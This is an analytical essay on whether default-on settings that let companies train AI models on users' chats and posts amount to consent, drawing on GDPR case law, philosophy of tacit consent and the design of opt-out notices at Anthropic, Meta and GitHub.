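# Whether default opt-in to AI training is meaningful consent

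## How a default setting turns personal data into training data

Companies that run chatbots and social networks use part of what people write there to train artificial intelligence models, the systems that generate text, code and images. Most of these companies use default-on training, also called "default opt-in", in which a setting lets the company train on a person's data unless that person turns it off. Defenders point out that anyone can change the setting. Critics reply that most people never do, and that doing nothing is a poor sign of agreement. The dispute is about user data, meaning the chats, posts, images, code and files that people create on a service, not text that companies collect from the open web.

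### From the keyboard to the model

Suppose a woman with a personal Google account asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether she can drink wine while taking an antidepressant. Google stores the question and the answer. A setting called Keep Activity determines how long Google keeps them and whether it can train on them, according to the answers to privacy questions that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in August 2026. With Keep Activity on, the chat stays in a log in her account for 18 months, unless she chooses another period or deletes it, and Google can use it to train generative models. With Keep Activity off, Google keeps the chat for 72 hours so that it can respond and protect the service, and it does not train on the chat unless she sends feedback on an answer. If she does, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats along with the feedback and may train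 on them.

Companies also try to remove details that identify the writer before a chat enters a training set. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes unlinking each chat with its chatbot, Claude, from the user's ID and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and postal and email addresses from conversations with its Copilot assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built a separate model for this purpose, and its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes the model as a tool that finds and masks such details.

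It is easier to remove names from a chat than to remove identifying context. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that people disclose more in a conversation than in a form or a search box, and that the surrounding details can still point to someone after identifiers are removed. They cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so it can cover a chat with no name in it.

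Some chats then go to human reviewers. At Google these include outside contractors, who receive the chats without the link to the user's account. They judge whether Gemini's answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years. Because the copies are no longer linked to an account, they aren't deleted when the user deletes her log, so Google could still have the question about wine long afterward.

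The last step is the training run, which is one of two broad kinds. In pretraining, engineers feed a model enormous amounts of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token. Most of the model's general command of language and facts comes from this stage. Later training, also called fine-tuning or post-training, uses a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example conversations, ratings and corrected answers, to shape how the model responds to people.

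Web text goes mainly into pretraining, while chats seem to go mainly into later training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* attributes ChatGPT's improvement partly to "further training" on users' conversations. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* lists thumbs-up ratings, colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models can learn from consumers. Public posts can be used at either stage. Thurrott, a technology site, reported in July 2024 that xAI first pretrained Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, on web text without X posts. xAI later used X posts for training and fine-tuning. Meta says that public and licensed data give its models breadth, public posts on its own platforms make them familiar with context, and people's conversations with its AI help them improve continuously. It says its training sets contain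 trillions of tokens but doesn't break that figure down by source, so outsiders can't tell how much the chats contribute.

### Why "default opt-in" misleads

An opt-in lets a company use data only after the person says yes, while an opt-out lets it use the data until the person says no. A third design, active choice, requires the person to pick yes or no before continuing, with neither answer preselected. Default-on training is an opt-out rather than an opt-in, because the company makes the selection and leaves the person a way to reverse it.

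Even specialists use "opt-in" and "opt-out" inconsistently. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop asking Claude users for explicit permission and would train on their chats unless they declined. King and colleagues call this a switch to "opt-out by default" in their main text, but in a footnote they call it a move "from opt-out for model training to opt-in". The two descriptions are compatible, because the first refers to the arrangement and the second to the user's starting position, which was out before the change and in after it. But a reader who saw only the footnote would conclude that Anthropic had started asking for permission, when it had stopped.

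Company language is similarly ambiguous. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that the code-hosting company would train on data from individual users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. A companion post lists the data GitHub may collect "should you decide to participate in this program", although users are included without having to decide anything.

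### Where the setting stands in late 2026

The broadest survey of chatbot defaults is by King and colleagues at Stanford University. They hand-coded 28 documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as the policies stood in May 2025, and a second team member checked each reading. They found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. This finding comes from written policies for every developer except Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't mention AI training and whose default is listed as "Not Specified" in the team's own comparison table. For Amazon, the team made a reasonable inference from a notice inside its Nova chatbot, which stated that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models".

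Companies revise these policies often, but the pages they published later mostly show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* is the most direct, describing data sharing as "enabled by default" on the personal Free, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists chats that "you choose to allow us to use" but omits whether the setting is on by default, so the Stanford account remains the better source on that point. GitHub adopted the default in April 2026 and justified the change partly by its fit with "established industry practices", a justification that becomes easier to make as more companies adopt the default.

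| Service | Starting position for individuals | How to stop training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI |
| Gemini | On for text; off for audio and live video | Turn off Keep Activity | King and colleagues; Google |
| Claude | On since autumn 2025 | Change the privacy settings | King and colleagues |
| Microsoft Copilot | On for signed-in adults, outside six countries (late 2025) | Opt out of model training in settings | Microsoft |
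| GitHub Copilot | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ since 24 April 2026 | Opt out under "Privacy" in settings | GitHub |
| Meta AI | On | No clear route in the policies of May 2025 | King and colleagues |
| Amazon Nova | Probably on (May 2025) | None specified | King and colleagues |

The switch does not control all training on user data. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off but rates a response, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own setting for the wider context of a user's coding environment, which the main switch does not affect. Anthropic may train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, whatever the user chose. All three leading chatbots also offer a temporary or incognito mode whose chats stay out of ordinary training even when the switch is on. Microsoft does not train on the conversations of users in Brazil,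 mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, a list that includes no EU member state. It says it may eventually extend training to some of these countries, and that it would do so gradually, partly to comply with local privacy laws.

Surfshark's *AI training on social media* (2026) examined ten large social networks and found that eight train on user data by default. Discord stated that it does not, and Kwai, a video app popular in Brazil, did not explain its practice. This is the only recent count for social networks, and Surfshark has some interest in an alarming result because it sells privacy software.

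Better evidence exists for four of the eight platforms. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU, with a right to object. Iceland's Data Protection Authority told LinkedIn users in *LinkedIn begins training its artificial intelligence model* that the relevant setting is automatically "On". X's help page explains how to deselect a box that allows training on public posts and Grok conversations, and ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported in August 2024 that X had switched the setting on for everyone without publicising it. For TikTok, Snapchat, Pinterest and Reddit, the count rests on Surfshark's reading of apps and policies. Surfshark found no opt-out on Reddit, which licenses its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI. If that is right, "default-on" understates Reddit's practice.

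### Businesses start from the other side

The same companies reverse the default for organisations. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, which developers use to build on its models, unless the customer explicitly opts in. GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise from training, and Microsoft excludes people who sign in with an organisational account. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports that Google does not train by default on accounts that a business manages.

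For the most part, organisations are excluded from training by default and individuals are not, even when they pay. King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which "paying customers" get privacy by default, but ChatGPT Pro and GitHub Copilot Pro+ are paid plans that start with training on. Microsoft, however, excludes people who use Copilot inside a personal or family Microsoft 365 subscription.

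Bargaining power is the most likely reason that business and consumer accounts have different defaults. A firm that buys thousands of accounts has lawyers who read the terms, trade secrets to protect and rival suppliers to turn to. An individual gets standard terms, and the AI company loses almost nothing if they leave. OpenAI presents training in its consumer setting as a benefit "for you and everyone who uses it". But it doesn't offer the same default to the customers with the best legal advice, which suggests it expects them to refuse.

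Another partial explanation is legal. When a business buys Claude, Anthropic treats the business as the controller, which decides what happens to personal data, and itself as a processor, which handles the data on the business's behalf. A processor has much less freedom to reuse chats for its own models. Employees' chats also contain a lot of other people's information, which the employer has duties to protect. These legal constraints would favour a protective default even if customer and supplier had equal power. Still, customers and suppliers settle much of this by contract, and individual users have no part in writing theirs.

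### Two questions about one setting

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only if it has at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, which include consent. Google relies on different grounds for different uses of Gemini in Europe. It relies on its contract with the user to answer her question about wine. It relies on legitimate interest, which can permit use without consent, to train on the text. It relies on consent to train on audio and on recordings from Gemini Live, the spoken version, and that setting is off by default. LinkedIn also relies on legitimate interest for its training in Europe, according to the support page quoted in TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles*.

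So Google's position is that it can train on a European user's text without her agreement. It does not argue that she agreed by leaving Keep Activity unchanged. Whether leaving a setting unchanged counts as consent is therefore a separate question from whether the company may train on the data without consent.

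## When silence counts as consent, in law and in ethics

Under the GDPR, a person who leaves a default training setting unchanged has not consented to training. Ethically, people can sometimes consent by saying nothing, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. A training default could in principle obtain consent this way, but most defaults now in use do not.

### What the GDPR means by consent

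Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to show that the person consented. If it asks for consent inside a longer document, such as a contract, it must set the request clearly apart from the rest. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the controller made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service doesn't need.

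The GDPR opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and guide courts in interpreting them. Recital 32 gives examples of consent, including ticking a box and "choosing technical settings". It then states: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." A user can therefore consent by turning on a training setting, which is an affirmative act, but not by leaving untouched a setting that was already on.

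### A lottery and a phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, has applied this definition to preselected choices twice. *Planet49* (2019) concerned a promotional lottery that Planet49, an online gaming company, ran on a German website in September 2013. Below the fields for entrants' names and addresses were two checkboxes. The first, which was empty, covered advertising from sponsors, and entrants had to tick it to take part. The second was already ticked. It allowed Planet49 to place cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and to use them to track the entrant's behaviour on advertisers' websites.

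A federation of German consumer organisations sued, but the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt rejected its complaint about the pre-ticked box. The court reasoned that the text was clear enough and that users would realise they could remove the tick. Supporters of default opt-in to AI training make much the same argument today. On appeal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether a box that people must untick to refuse can produce valid consent.

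The CJEU held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies. Consent requires an "indication" of a person's wishes, which implies active behaviour, and leaving a tick in place is passive. The court also reasoned that nobody can objectively establish whether a person who left the tick there had agreed, since that person may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. It reached this result under the 1995 directive and held that it followed all the more under the GDPR, which replaced the directive and defines consent more strictly. Entrants had pressed a button to take part in Planet49's lottery, but the company could not infer from their wish to enter that they also wanted the cookies.

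A training switch that is on by default works in the same way, and Global Compliance News' *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020) treats a slider set to "on" by default as equivalent to a pre-ticked box. If anything, the switch is weaker evidence of agreement, because every Planet49 entrant had to fill in the page containing the box, whereas a user may never open the menu that contains the training switch. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, is just as strict about scrolling. It revised its consent guidelines in May 2020 partly to address the practice, and Lefevre's *Cookie Walls And Scrolling Don't Make The Grade* reports the board's position that scrolling or swiping through a page never counts as consent.

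In *Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (2020), the CJEU held that a company relying on consent must prove that the customer gave it. In March 2018, the mobile operator Orange România signed up customers on written contracts and attached copies of their identity documents. Each contract included a clause stating that the customer knew about the copying and agreed to it. Sales agents had crossed the box beside this clause on some contracts before the customers signed. Orange said its agents had first explained the copying and obtained spoken agreement. Customers could refuse and still get a contract, but they had to sign a special form recording the refusal. Romania's data protection authority fined Orange and ordered it to destroy the copies, and Orange challenged the decision in a Bucharest court.

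That court asked the CJEU whether such a contract can demonstrate consent. The judges answered that the company must prove that the customer agreed by active behaviour, after receiving clear information about the use of the data. The contract could not prove this if Orange had ticked the box itself, if the terms could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree, or if the extra form unduly restricted their freedom to object. The judges left most of the fact-finding to the Bucharest court, but they stated flatly that Orange cannot require customers "actively to express their refusal".

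An opt-out that a company presents as consent is such a requirement. The company would also have trouble meeting the burden of proof, because for most users its records would show only that the setting still has its original value. Someone who read the notice and approved would have the same record as someone who never heard of the setting, so the company can't prove that either of them agreed.

### The other conditions

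Leaving a default-on setting untouched is therefore not an affirmative act and does not prove consent, whatever the service. Whether the setting meets the remaining conditions depends on its design.

Under Recital 42, consent is free only if people have a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw "without detriment". ChatGPT meets this test fairly well, because a user can turn training off and keep using the service as before. Gemini does less well, because a user who turns off Keep Activity to refuse training also loses her chat history. Lawyers could argue about whether that loss is serious enough to count as a detriment, but training doesn't require tying the two together. The CJEU addressed a similar problem in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority. According to IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, the ruling means that users should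 be able to refuse particular uses of data that the service doesn't need without having to leave it, and that the platform should offer them an equivalent alternative, such as a paid version. The court also held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, although its dominance counts against it because users who lack alternatives are less free to refuse.

Consent is specific only if the person agrees to the particular use of the data. Creating an account or accepting the terms of service isn't agreeing to training, just as entering the lottery wasn't accepting cookies. A user who turns on a switch that controls only training could be giving specific consent. Keep Activity is less likely to meet this requirement, because a user who leaves it on to preserve her chats hasn't indicated whether she agrees to training.

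The information condition is demanding. In *Orange România* the CJEU said people must be told things such as the type of data, the identity of the controller, the purposes, and the period and procedures of the processing, in a way that lets them easily work out the consequences. For Gemini that would presumably include the human review of chats and how long Google keeps the reviewed copies. The companies publish most of this, but the court refused to treat even a signature as proof of consent without some sign that the customer had read and digested the clause. A switch that nobody has touched is weaker evidence of that than a signature.

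Better notices could make consent informed, and separate switches could make it specific, but users would still not have done anything to agree. Google's practice in Europe is consistent with this, since it leaves the setting off where it relies on consent.

### Silence as an answer

Outside data protection law, silence often works as consent. A guide to running meetings from Hampden-Sydney College describes how a chair asks whether there are any corrections to the minutes, pauses, and, if no one speaks, declares the minutes approved.

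In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), the political philosopher A. John Simmons argued against John Locke's claim that people consent to a government simply by living in its territory or travelling on its roads. In that paper and in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he treats consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only the consenter may act, which a person can do only knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily. On this account, tacit consent has to meet the same standard as spoken consent, and differs only in that the person expresses it by staying silent.

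In Simmons's example, the chairman of a board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday and that attendance is compulsory, then asks, "Any objections?" The members stay silent. They have consented, provided that all of them were awake and heard him. Simmons then sets out five conditions that must all hold for silence to count as consent.

| Condition | The board meeting | An untouched training setting |
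|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for consent | The chairman asks aloud | Only if the user has seen and understood a notice |
| There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object | The pause after the question | The user can object at any time, but often nobody invites her to |
| The person knows when that period ends | The chairman moves on | The user can't tell when the company will use a chat |
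| Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy | A member speaks up | Usually a few taps, once the user knows where to look |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences | None | Usually none |

The setting largely meets Simmons's conditions that people can object easily and without severe consequences. Simmons imagines a chairman who accepts objections only from members who cut off an arm, and a board whose traditions require objectors to perform a perfect back handspring. Turning off a switch is far easier and less harmful. Even losing a chat history wouldn't defeat consent for Simmons, who excludes only "extremely detrimental" consequences, a far more lenient standard than the GDPR's. With exceptions such as Reddit, where Surfshark found no opt-out at all, most services do let anyone change the setting, as its defenders often point out, but this doesn't address the conditions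 that the setting fails.

The obvious problem with treating a user's silence as consent is awareness, but timing is the more interesting one. Silence becomes an answer only when the time for answering runs out. Chairman Jones's brief pause ends, so he can tell when nobody has objected. A permanent switch has no such deadline, though a company might argue that it is more generous than a brief pause, and for a user who later changes her mind, it is. Meanwhile, the company may already be training on what she wrote, and turning the switch off afterwards may not undo that. GitHub came closer than most to setting a deadline by naming the date on which its new default would take effect, so a user who read the announcement knew when her silence would start to matter.

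Some philosophers require less than Simmons does for silence to count as consent. Under Joseph Raz's definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a person consents by doing or omitting something in the belief that this will change what someone else may or must do, that it will have this effect because she believes it will, and that observers will understand it that way. The definition helps the companies a little because it requires belief rather than intention. Suppose a user reads that a service will train on her chats unless she objects, and she keeps chatting because she wants an answer to her question. She may not intend to authorise anything, but Raz's definition could still count her as consenting if she believes that carrying on gives the company permission and that others will see it so. It doesn't cover a user who has never thought about the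 matter.

Sanford Goldberg claims that competent speakers in a conversation are entitled to assume that a listener who says nothing accepts what they said, unless something defeats that assumption. *Silence and Objecting* (2018) objects that this view is out of touch with the actual world. The chapter draws on a tradition in philosophy that asks how a theory looks to members of subordinated groups. People with less power often have reasons to keep quiet that have nothing to do with agreement. Even if Goldberg is right about conversation, a line in a privacy policy isn't part of one, and the user may never have read it.

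Two defences of tacit consent come from political theory. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent. Both could allow for defaults, but they deal with governments, which can hardly ask each resident separately about the whole system of rule. An AI company can ask every user about training at the next login, which makes it much less reasonable for the company to presume the answer.

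### Acquiescing and authorising

Suppose now that a user knows about the setting and dislikes it, but assumes the company will do what it wants anyway and leaves it on. By Simmons's test, she might have consented if the company had asked her clearly and given her a deadline. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, writing about medicine and research, require more. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), they argue that a patient who gives informed consent authorises a proposal rather than merely acquiescing in it or complying with it. She gives someone else permission to act and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. To do this, she must understand substantially what she is authorising, be substantially free from control by others, and intend to authorise it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to the doctor's orders to a child who submits to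 a spanking from the school principal without having given permission for it.

The resigned user is closer to that child than to the board member. She knows what is happening and does not resist, but she has not used her authority to allow it. But an observer couldn't tell her apart from a user who considered the question and was happy to contribute.

This is a high standard for a chatbot setting, and not everyone accepts it even for research on human subjects. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges it there and proposes a model based on fair dealing between the parties. A company might prefer this model, since it could argue that a free chatbot is a fair exchange for some training data. It would still have to explain why training is also on by default for users who pay for ChatGPT Pro or GitHub Copilot Pro+. Faden and Beauchamp accept that doctors may make many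 routine, low-risk decisions without asking the patient. One could class training as such a decision, but this would be an argument that the company doesn't need consent, not that it has it.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorisation from "effective consent", which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Their example is Carol, a nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin sister. She has thought about it for years and understands it thoroughly, but in her state nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. She has therefore authorised the operation without giving effective consent. Conversely, a patient who signs a form she hasn't understood may give effective consent without authorising the treatment.

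The distinction helps to explain why the GDPR is stricter than Simmons. A chairman can look around the table to check that everyone is awake, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't check its users this way, and neither can a regulator or a judge. The rule against silence therefore excludes some users like Carol, who read the notice, approve and deliberately leave the switch on. They may have authorised training in every sense that matters morally, but their silence still doesn't count as consent in law. This is a real drawback, but a small one, because the company can remove it by asking them to tap "yes".

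### Organ donation and presumed consent

The fullest debate about defaults of this kind concerns organ donation. In an opt-out system, often called "presumed consent", doctors may take organs from a dead person who never registered an objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*, the leading argument for this system is that many people favour donation but never get round to signing up, so an opt-out default would give more of them what they want and save more patients. Companies could defend training defaults in the same way, by arguing that many users wouldn't mind contributing, few will ever look for a setting to turn on, and the resulting models are better for everybody.

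Opponents of presumed consent have two main replies. Eike-Henner Kluge argues that a person's rights over her body give others a duty not to interfere with it, which only her consent can lift. Robert Veatch argues that any default will be wrong for some people, but that taking organs from someone who would have refused is worse than failing to take them from someone who would have agreed, because everyone is entitled to refuse the removal of their organs, but nobody is entitled to demand it.

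Veatch's comparison applies fairly well to AI training. A company that trains on the chats of a user who would have refused has used her words against her wishes, perhaps permanently. A user who would have agreed but is left out loses almost nothing and can still opt in. Using chats without consent is a smaller wrong than taking a kidney without consent, but the benefit is also smaller, since one person's chats make very little difference to a model, while one kidney can transform a patient's life.

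Defenders of opt-out organ donation answer that we have to do something with the bodies of the dead, whether or not they consented, and that doctors treat unconscious patients without consent even though some of them would have objected. These answers are persuasive because the people concerned can't respond, but chatbot users can. Organ donation also has a safeguard that AI training lacks, since no one else speaks up for a silent chatbot user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in nearly all countries, doctors will not take organs if the family objects, even where the law would allow it.

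*Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (Saunders, 2012) defends the opt-out system on different grounds, which suit the companies better. Saunders agrees with the critics that nobody can presume consent, because consent is an action that a person has either taken or not, whatever her attitude to donation. But Saunders argues that a person can consent through her conduct, and that under certain background conditions, failing to register an objection is actual consent. This applies the reasoning of Simmons's boardroom example to a whole country. Whether silence counts as consent then depends on whether those conditions hold, and to meet them a government has to make sure that people know about the register and can use it.

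Opt-out systems also lose detail about what people want. *Take my kidneys* (2022) points out that people often want to donate some organs and not others. A person who signs up as a donor can say which ones, but a person who stays silent has no occasion to. The paper considers this a serious problem where governments justify the default by appealing to people's preferences. The same problem arises with training data. Someone might gladly let a company learn from her spreadsheet formulas but not from her question about antidepressants, and a single setting left at its default can't record that difference.

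### When a default matches what people want

Saunders's argument suggests that a good training default would come with a short notice to every user. The notice would name a date and include a button for refusing on the same screen, and those who pressed it would lose no features. If a user read the notice, thought it over and left the setting on, it would be strange for her to complain later that she had never agreed. Her silence would be consent in the ordinary moral sense, even though the GDPR wouldn't recognise it. Defaults also save people from answering a question about every feature of every app, and where most people would choose the same thing, setting it for them in advance seems considerate.

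A company may correctly guess what a person wants and still lack her permission. Suppose a man would happily lend his neighbour a ladder. If the neighbour takes it from the garage while the man is out, he may not mind, but he hasn't lent it. Simmons makes the same point by separating the attitude of consent from the act. Of the two, only the act alters anyone's rights, and it does so even if the person who performs it has doubts. Evidence that most users approve of training would therefore count in the default's favour, because it would show that the default upsets few people, but it wouldn't show that those users had given the company permission.

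The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* accepts only one kind of hypothetical consent as a genuine justification by consent, namely what a person would have agreed to had she been able, as with an unconscious injured patient. Appeals to what people would have agreed to if pressed for an answer, or to what fully rational people would accept, are attempts to show that an arrangement is good or acceptable whether or not anyone consented. The argument that users would agree to AI training if asked is an appeal of this second kind. It may be a good argument, but its success depends on the merits of training.

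Treating silence as consent may also rest on a wrong guess about what people would choose. When Virginia and Texas tried requiring a choice about organ donation, people under pressure to choose tended to say no, although supporters of donation had long hoped they would say yes. The refusals might reflect irritation at the question more than a settled view, and the decision concerned organs, not chat data. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring approval from silence.

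The companies could also appeal to fairness. OpenAI says training benefits everyone who uses its product, and one could argue that people who enjoy a model improved by other users' chats ought to contribute their own. Simmons allows for obligations of this sort. Someone who joins a baseball game may be bound by the umpire's decisions without having consented to them, because she is taking advantage of a scheme that depends on everyone following the rules. Simmons criticizes Locke for mistaking such obligations for consent. Chatbot users may owe something to one another. If so, business customers should owe it too, since they use the same improved models, but the companies exempt them by default.

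The companies' best remaining case for treating silence as consent is a well-designed default, with a notice, a deadline and an easy way to refuse. But a company that built one would already be interrupting the user, and replacing the preselected answer with "yes" and "no" buttons would require only a single tap from her. By keeping the preselection, the company would mainly gain data from people who dismissed the notice without reading it, and their silence isn't consent under either Simmons's account or the GDPR.

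## How companies present the choice

Since April 2025, Meta, Anthropic and GitHub have each changed the terms on which they train AI. Anthropic put the user's choice in a pop-up, Meta in a form behind a notification, and GitHub in a settings menu. In October 2026, Meta proposed new terms for its business customers that included permission to train in the contract and offered no setting.

Besides preselecting an answer, a designer can steer people by making one button bigger than another, adding steps to the option the company doesn't want, or putting two questions behind a single click. Critics call an interface deceptive, or a "dark pattern", when it leads people into choices they wouldn't make if they saw the options set out plainly. An interface can do this even when all its text is accurate, because the layout can lead most people to the button that suits the company.

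### Anthropic's pop-up

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on a user's chats only if the user had turned on a setting, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a memo for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic then presented its new consumer terms to existing users in a pop-up with a large Accept button and a smaller toggle, already on, that allowed training.

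Suppose a man opens Claude that September to finish a cover letter. If he just presses Accept, he agrees to the new terms and leaves training on. To refuse training, he has to notice the toggle and switch it off before pressing Accept, which takes only one more tap.

Claude users could also put off the decision. *Claude users must now opt out* (The Decoder, 2025) reported a deadline of 28 September 2025, which Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so a user who ignored the pop-up and never came back contributed no training data under them.

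The company's case rests on requiring users to decide. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as "giving users the choice" to let the company use their data, and tells them they are "always in control". New users select a preference when they sign up, and anyone can change it later. Anthropic argues that the data will improve future models' coding and reasoning, and make its detection of scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. A screen that every active user must answer is an improvement on a switch in a menu that most people never open. It also asks a question and sets a deadline, which meets two of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent.

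Critics reply that one click accepted both the terms and the training. Users eventually had to press Accept to keep using Claude, so the click, like the button in Planet49's lottery, may show only that they wanted the service. The phrase "giving users the choice" is also a little misleading because, by Wheeler's account, users could already allow training, and Anthropic changed only the default.

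The critics are right about the toggle, which Anthropic could have left blank until the user chose, since it required an answer anyway. People who pressed Accept without looking also agreed to much longer storage, because Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The company says the longer period helps it develop models and improve safety. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training, but users can't allow training in general and keep the 30-day period, even though someone might reasonably agree to one and not the other.

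Wheeler notes that Anthropic also emailed users about the main changes, and that its revised terms cite a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. So Anthropic may not be treating the click as consent in the GDPR's sense, at least in Europe. Users would have had little reason to suspect this, because the pop-up looks like a request for permission.

### Meta's notices in Europe

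In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by people in the EU. It notified them in its apps and by email. The notices explained what data Meta would use, including people's conversations with its AI, and linked to an objection form. Meta included all adult users who did not object, and began training on 27 May.

The notices had a clear advantage over a settings menu because Meta sent them to people who had no reason to go looking. They could easily go unread among notifications about birthdays and friend requests, but anyone who read one could reach the objection form directly. Meta described the form as "easy to find, read, and use" and promised to honour every objection. It also counted objections received before the launch, so people who had objected in 2024 didn't need to do so again.

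Meta's 2024 objection form was harder to use because it required people to explain how the training would affect them. Even someone who simply disliked the idea had to write a justification before refusing. Meta had planned to begin training that year but delayed it while regulators clarified the law, and in 2025 it made the explanation optional. Meta had a legal reason to ask, because Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object on grounds relating to their "particular situation". But it was free to accept objections without reasons, and requiring a written explanation makes people more likely to give up.

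Even the later form is harder to find for anyone who swiped away the notification in 2025. Cole (2026) describes the route as of October 2026 in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, an article for the technology site 404 Media. On a phone, Instagram users opened the menu, went to the privacy centre and chose to object, which led to a form asking why. On a computer, Cole opened the privacy centre, clicked "Submit a privacy rights request" at the bottom of the page, selected Instagram and clicked a question about how to object. She then had to choose between objecting to Meta AI's use of her information and a separate option concerning third parties.

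Two users who posted walkthroughs said that Meta had emailed them to approve their objections. The word "approve" makes refusal sound like a favour. Cole, whose accounts are American, could not see the options when she browsed from the United States. They appeared when she used software to make her connection seem to come from London, but the form returned an error saying that it was available only in certain regions.

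Cole writes that the GDPR "requires explicit consent to use personal data", a common mistake in discussions of these settings. Consent is only one of the possible legal bases, and Meta relies on another, legitimate interest, for this training. Whether it may do so is a separate legal dispute, but an objection form makes sense only if legitimate interest is the basis.

### GitHub's settings menu

GitHub announced its change in two blog posts on 25 March 2026, 30 days before it took effect. The instruction for refusing is "Opt out in settings under 'Privacy.'" A developer who has read the announcement can easily refuse by changing one setting, without giving a reason or losing any Copilot features.

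A developer who hasn't read GitHub's notice sees no difference in Copilot between 23 and 24 April. From 24 April, however, GitHub may train on her interactions with Copilot, including her prompts, the suggestions she accepts or edits, the code around her cursor, her comments, her file names and how she moves through a project. GitHub gives a more specific reason than most companies for wanting this data. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and found that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages.

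Many users had a good reason not to check their Copilot settings. In Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a developer at the Japanese technology company admits paying little attention to how GitHub handled Copilot data, and recalls that GitHub had clearly promised not to train on data from any plan. To keep the same protection, a user who had reasonably believed that promise in 2025 now had to learn that it had ended and go to a settings menu she had never needed.

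GitHub automatically kept users out of training if they had previously turned off a setting that let it collect data for product improvement. This protected the people most likely to object. But users who had left the older setting on had, at most, accepted product improvement under a promise of no training, and GitHub took their silence as acceptance of a new purpose. Heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reports that the change also doesn't affect students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free.

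GitHub does not train on private repositories (code projects closed to the public) "at rest", meaning while they sit in storage. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, it processes pieces of her code, and GitHub may train on those pieces unless she has opted out. GitHub explains that it chose the phrase "at rest" deliberately, so it isn't concealing this, but a developer who skims the post could easily conclude that her private code is excluded from training.

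GitHub also wrote the default into its contract. Under a new section of its terms, users grant GitHub and its affiliates, which include Microsoft, a licence to train on their prompts and Copilot's replies "unless you opt out". For personal data in Europe and the UK, GitHub names legitimate interest as its legal basis. A user there who leaves the default on therefore grants a licence under the contract, but GitHub doesn't claim that the user consented under data protection law. Opting out stops further collection.

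### Permission inside a contract

Meta's proposed commercial terms had no opt-out switch. They applied to anyone using Meta's products for business, and Kubicki (2026) points out in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* that this included companies that had never bought an advertisement. A baker with a Facebook page for her shop would have been covered. The terms would have applied to the contents of her own website as well as her Facebook posts, and Meta could have visited and copied the site with automated programs called crawlers or scrapers.

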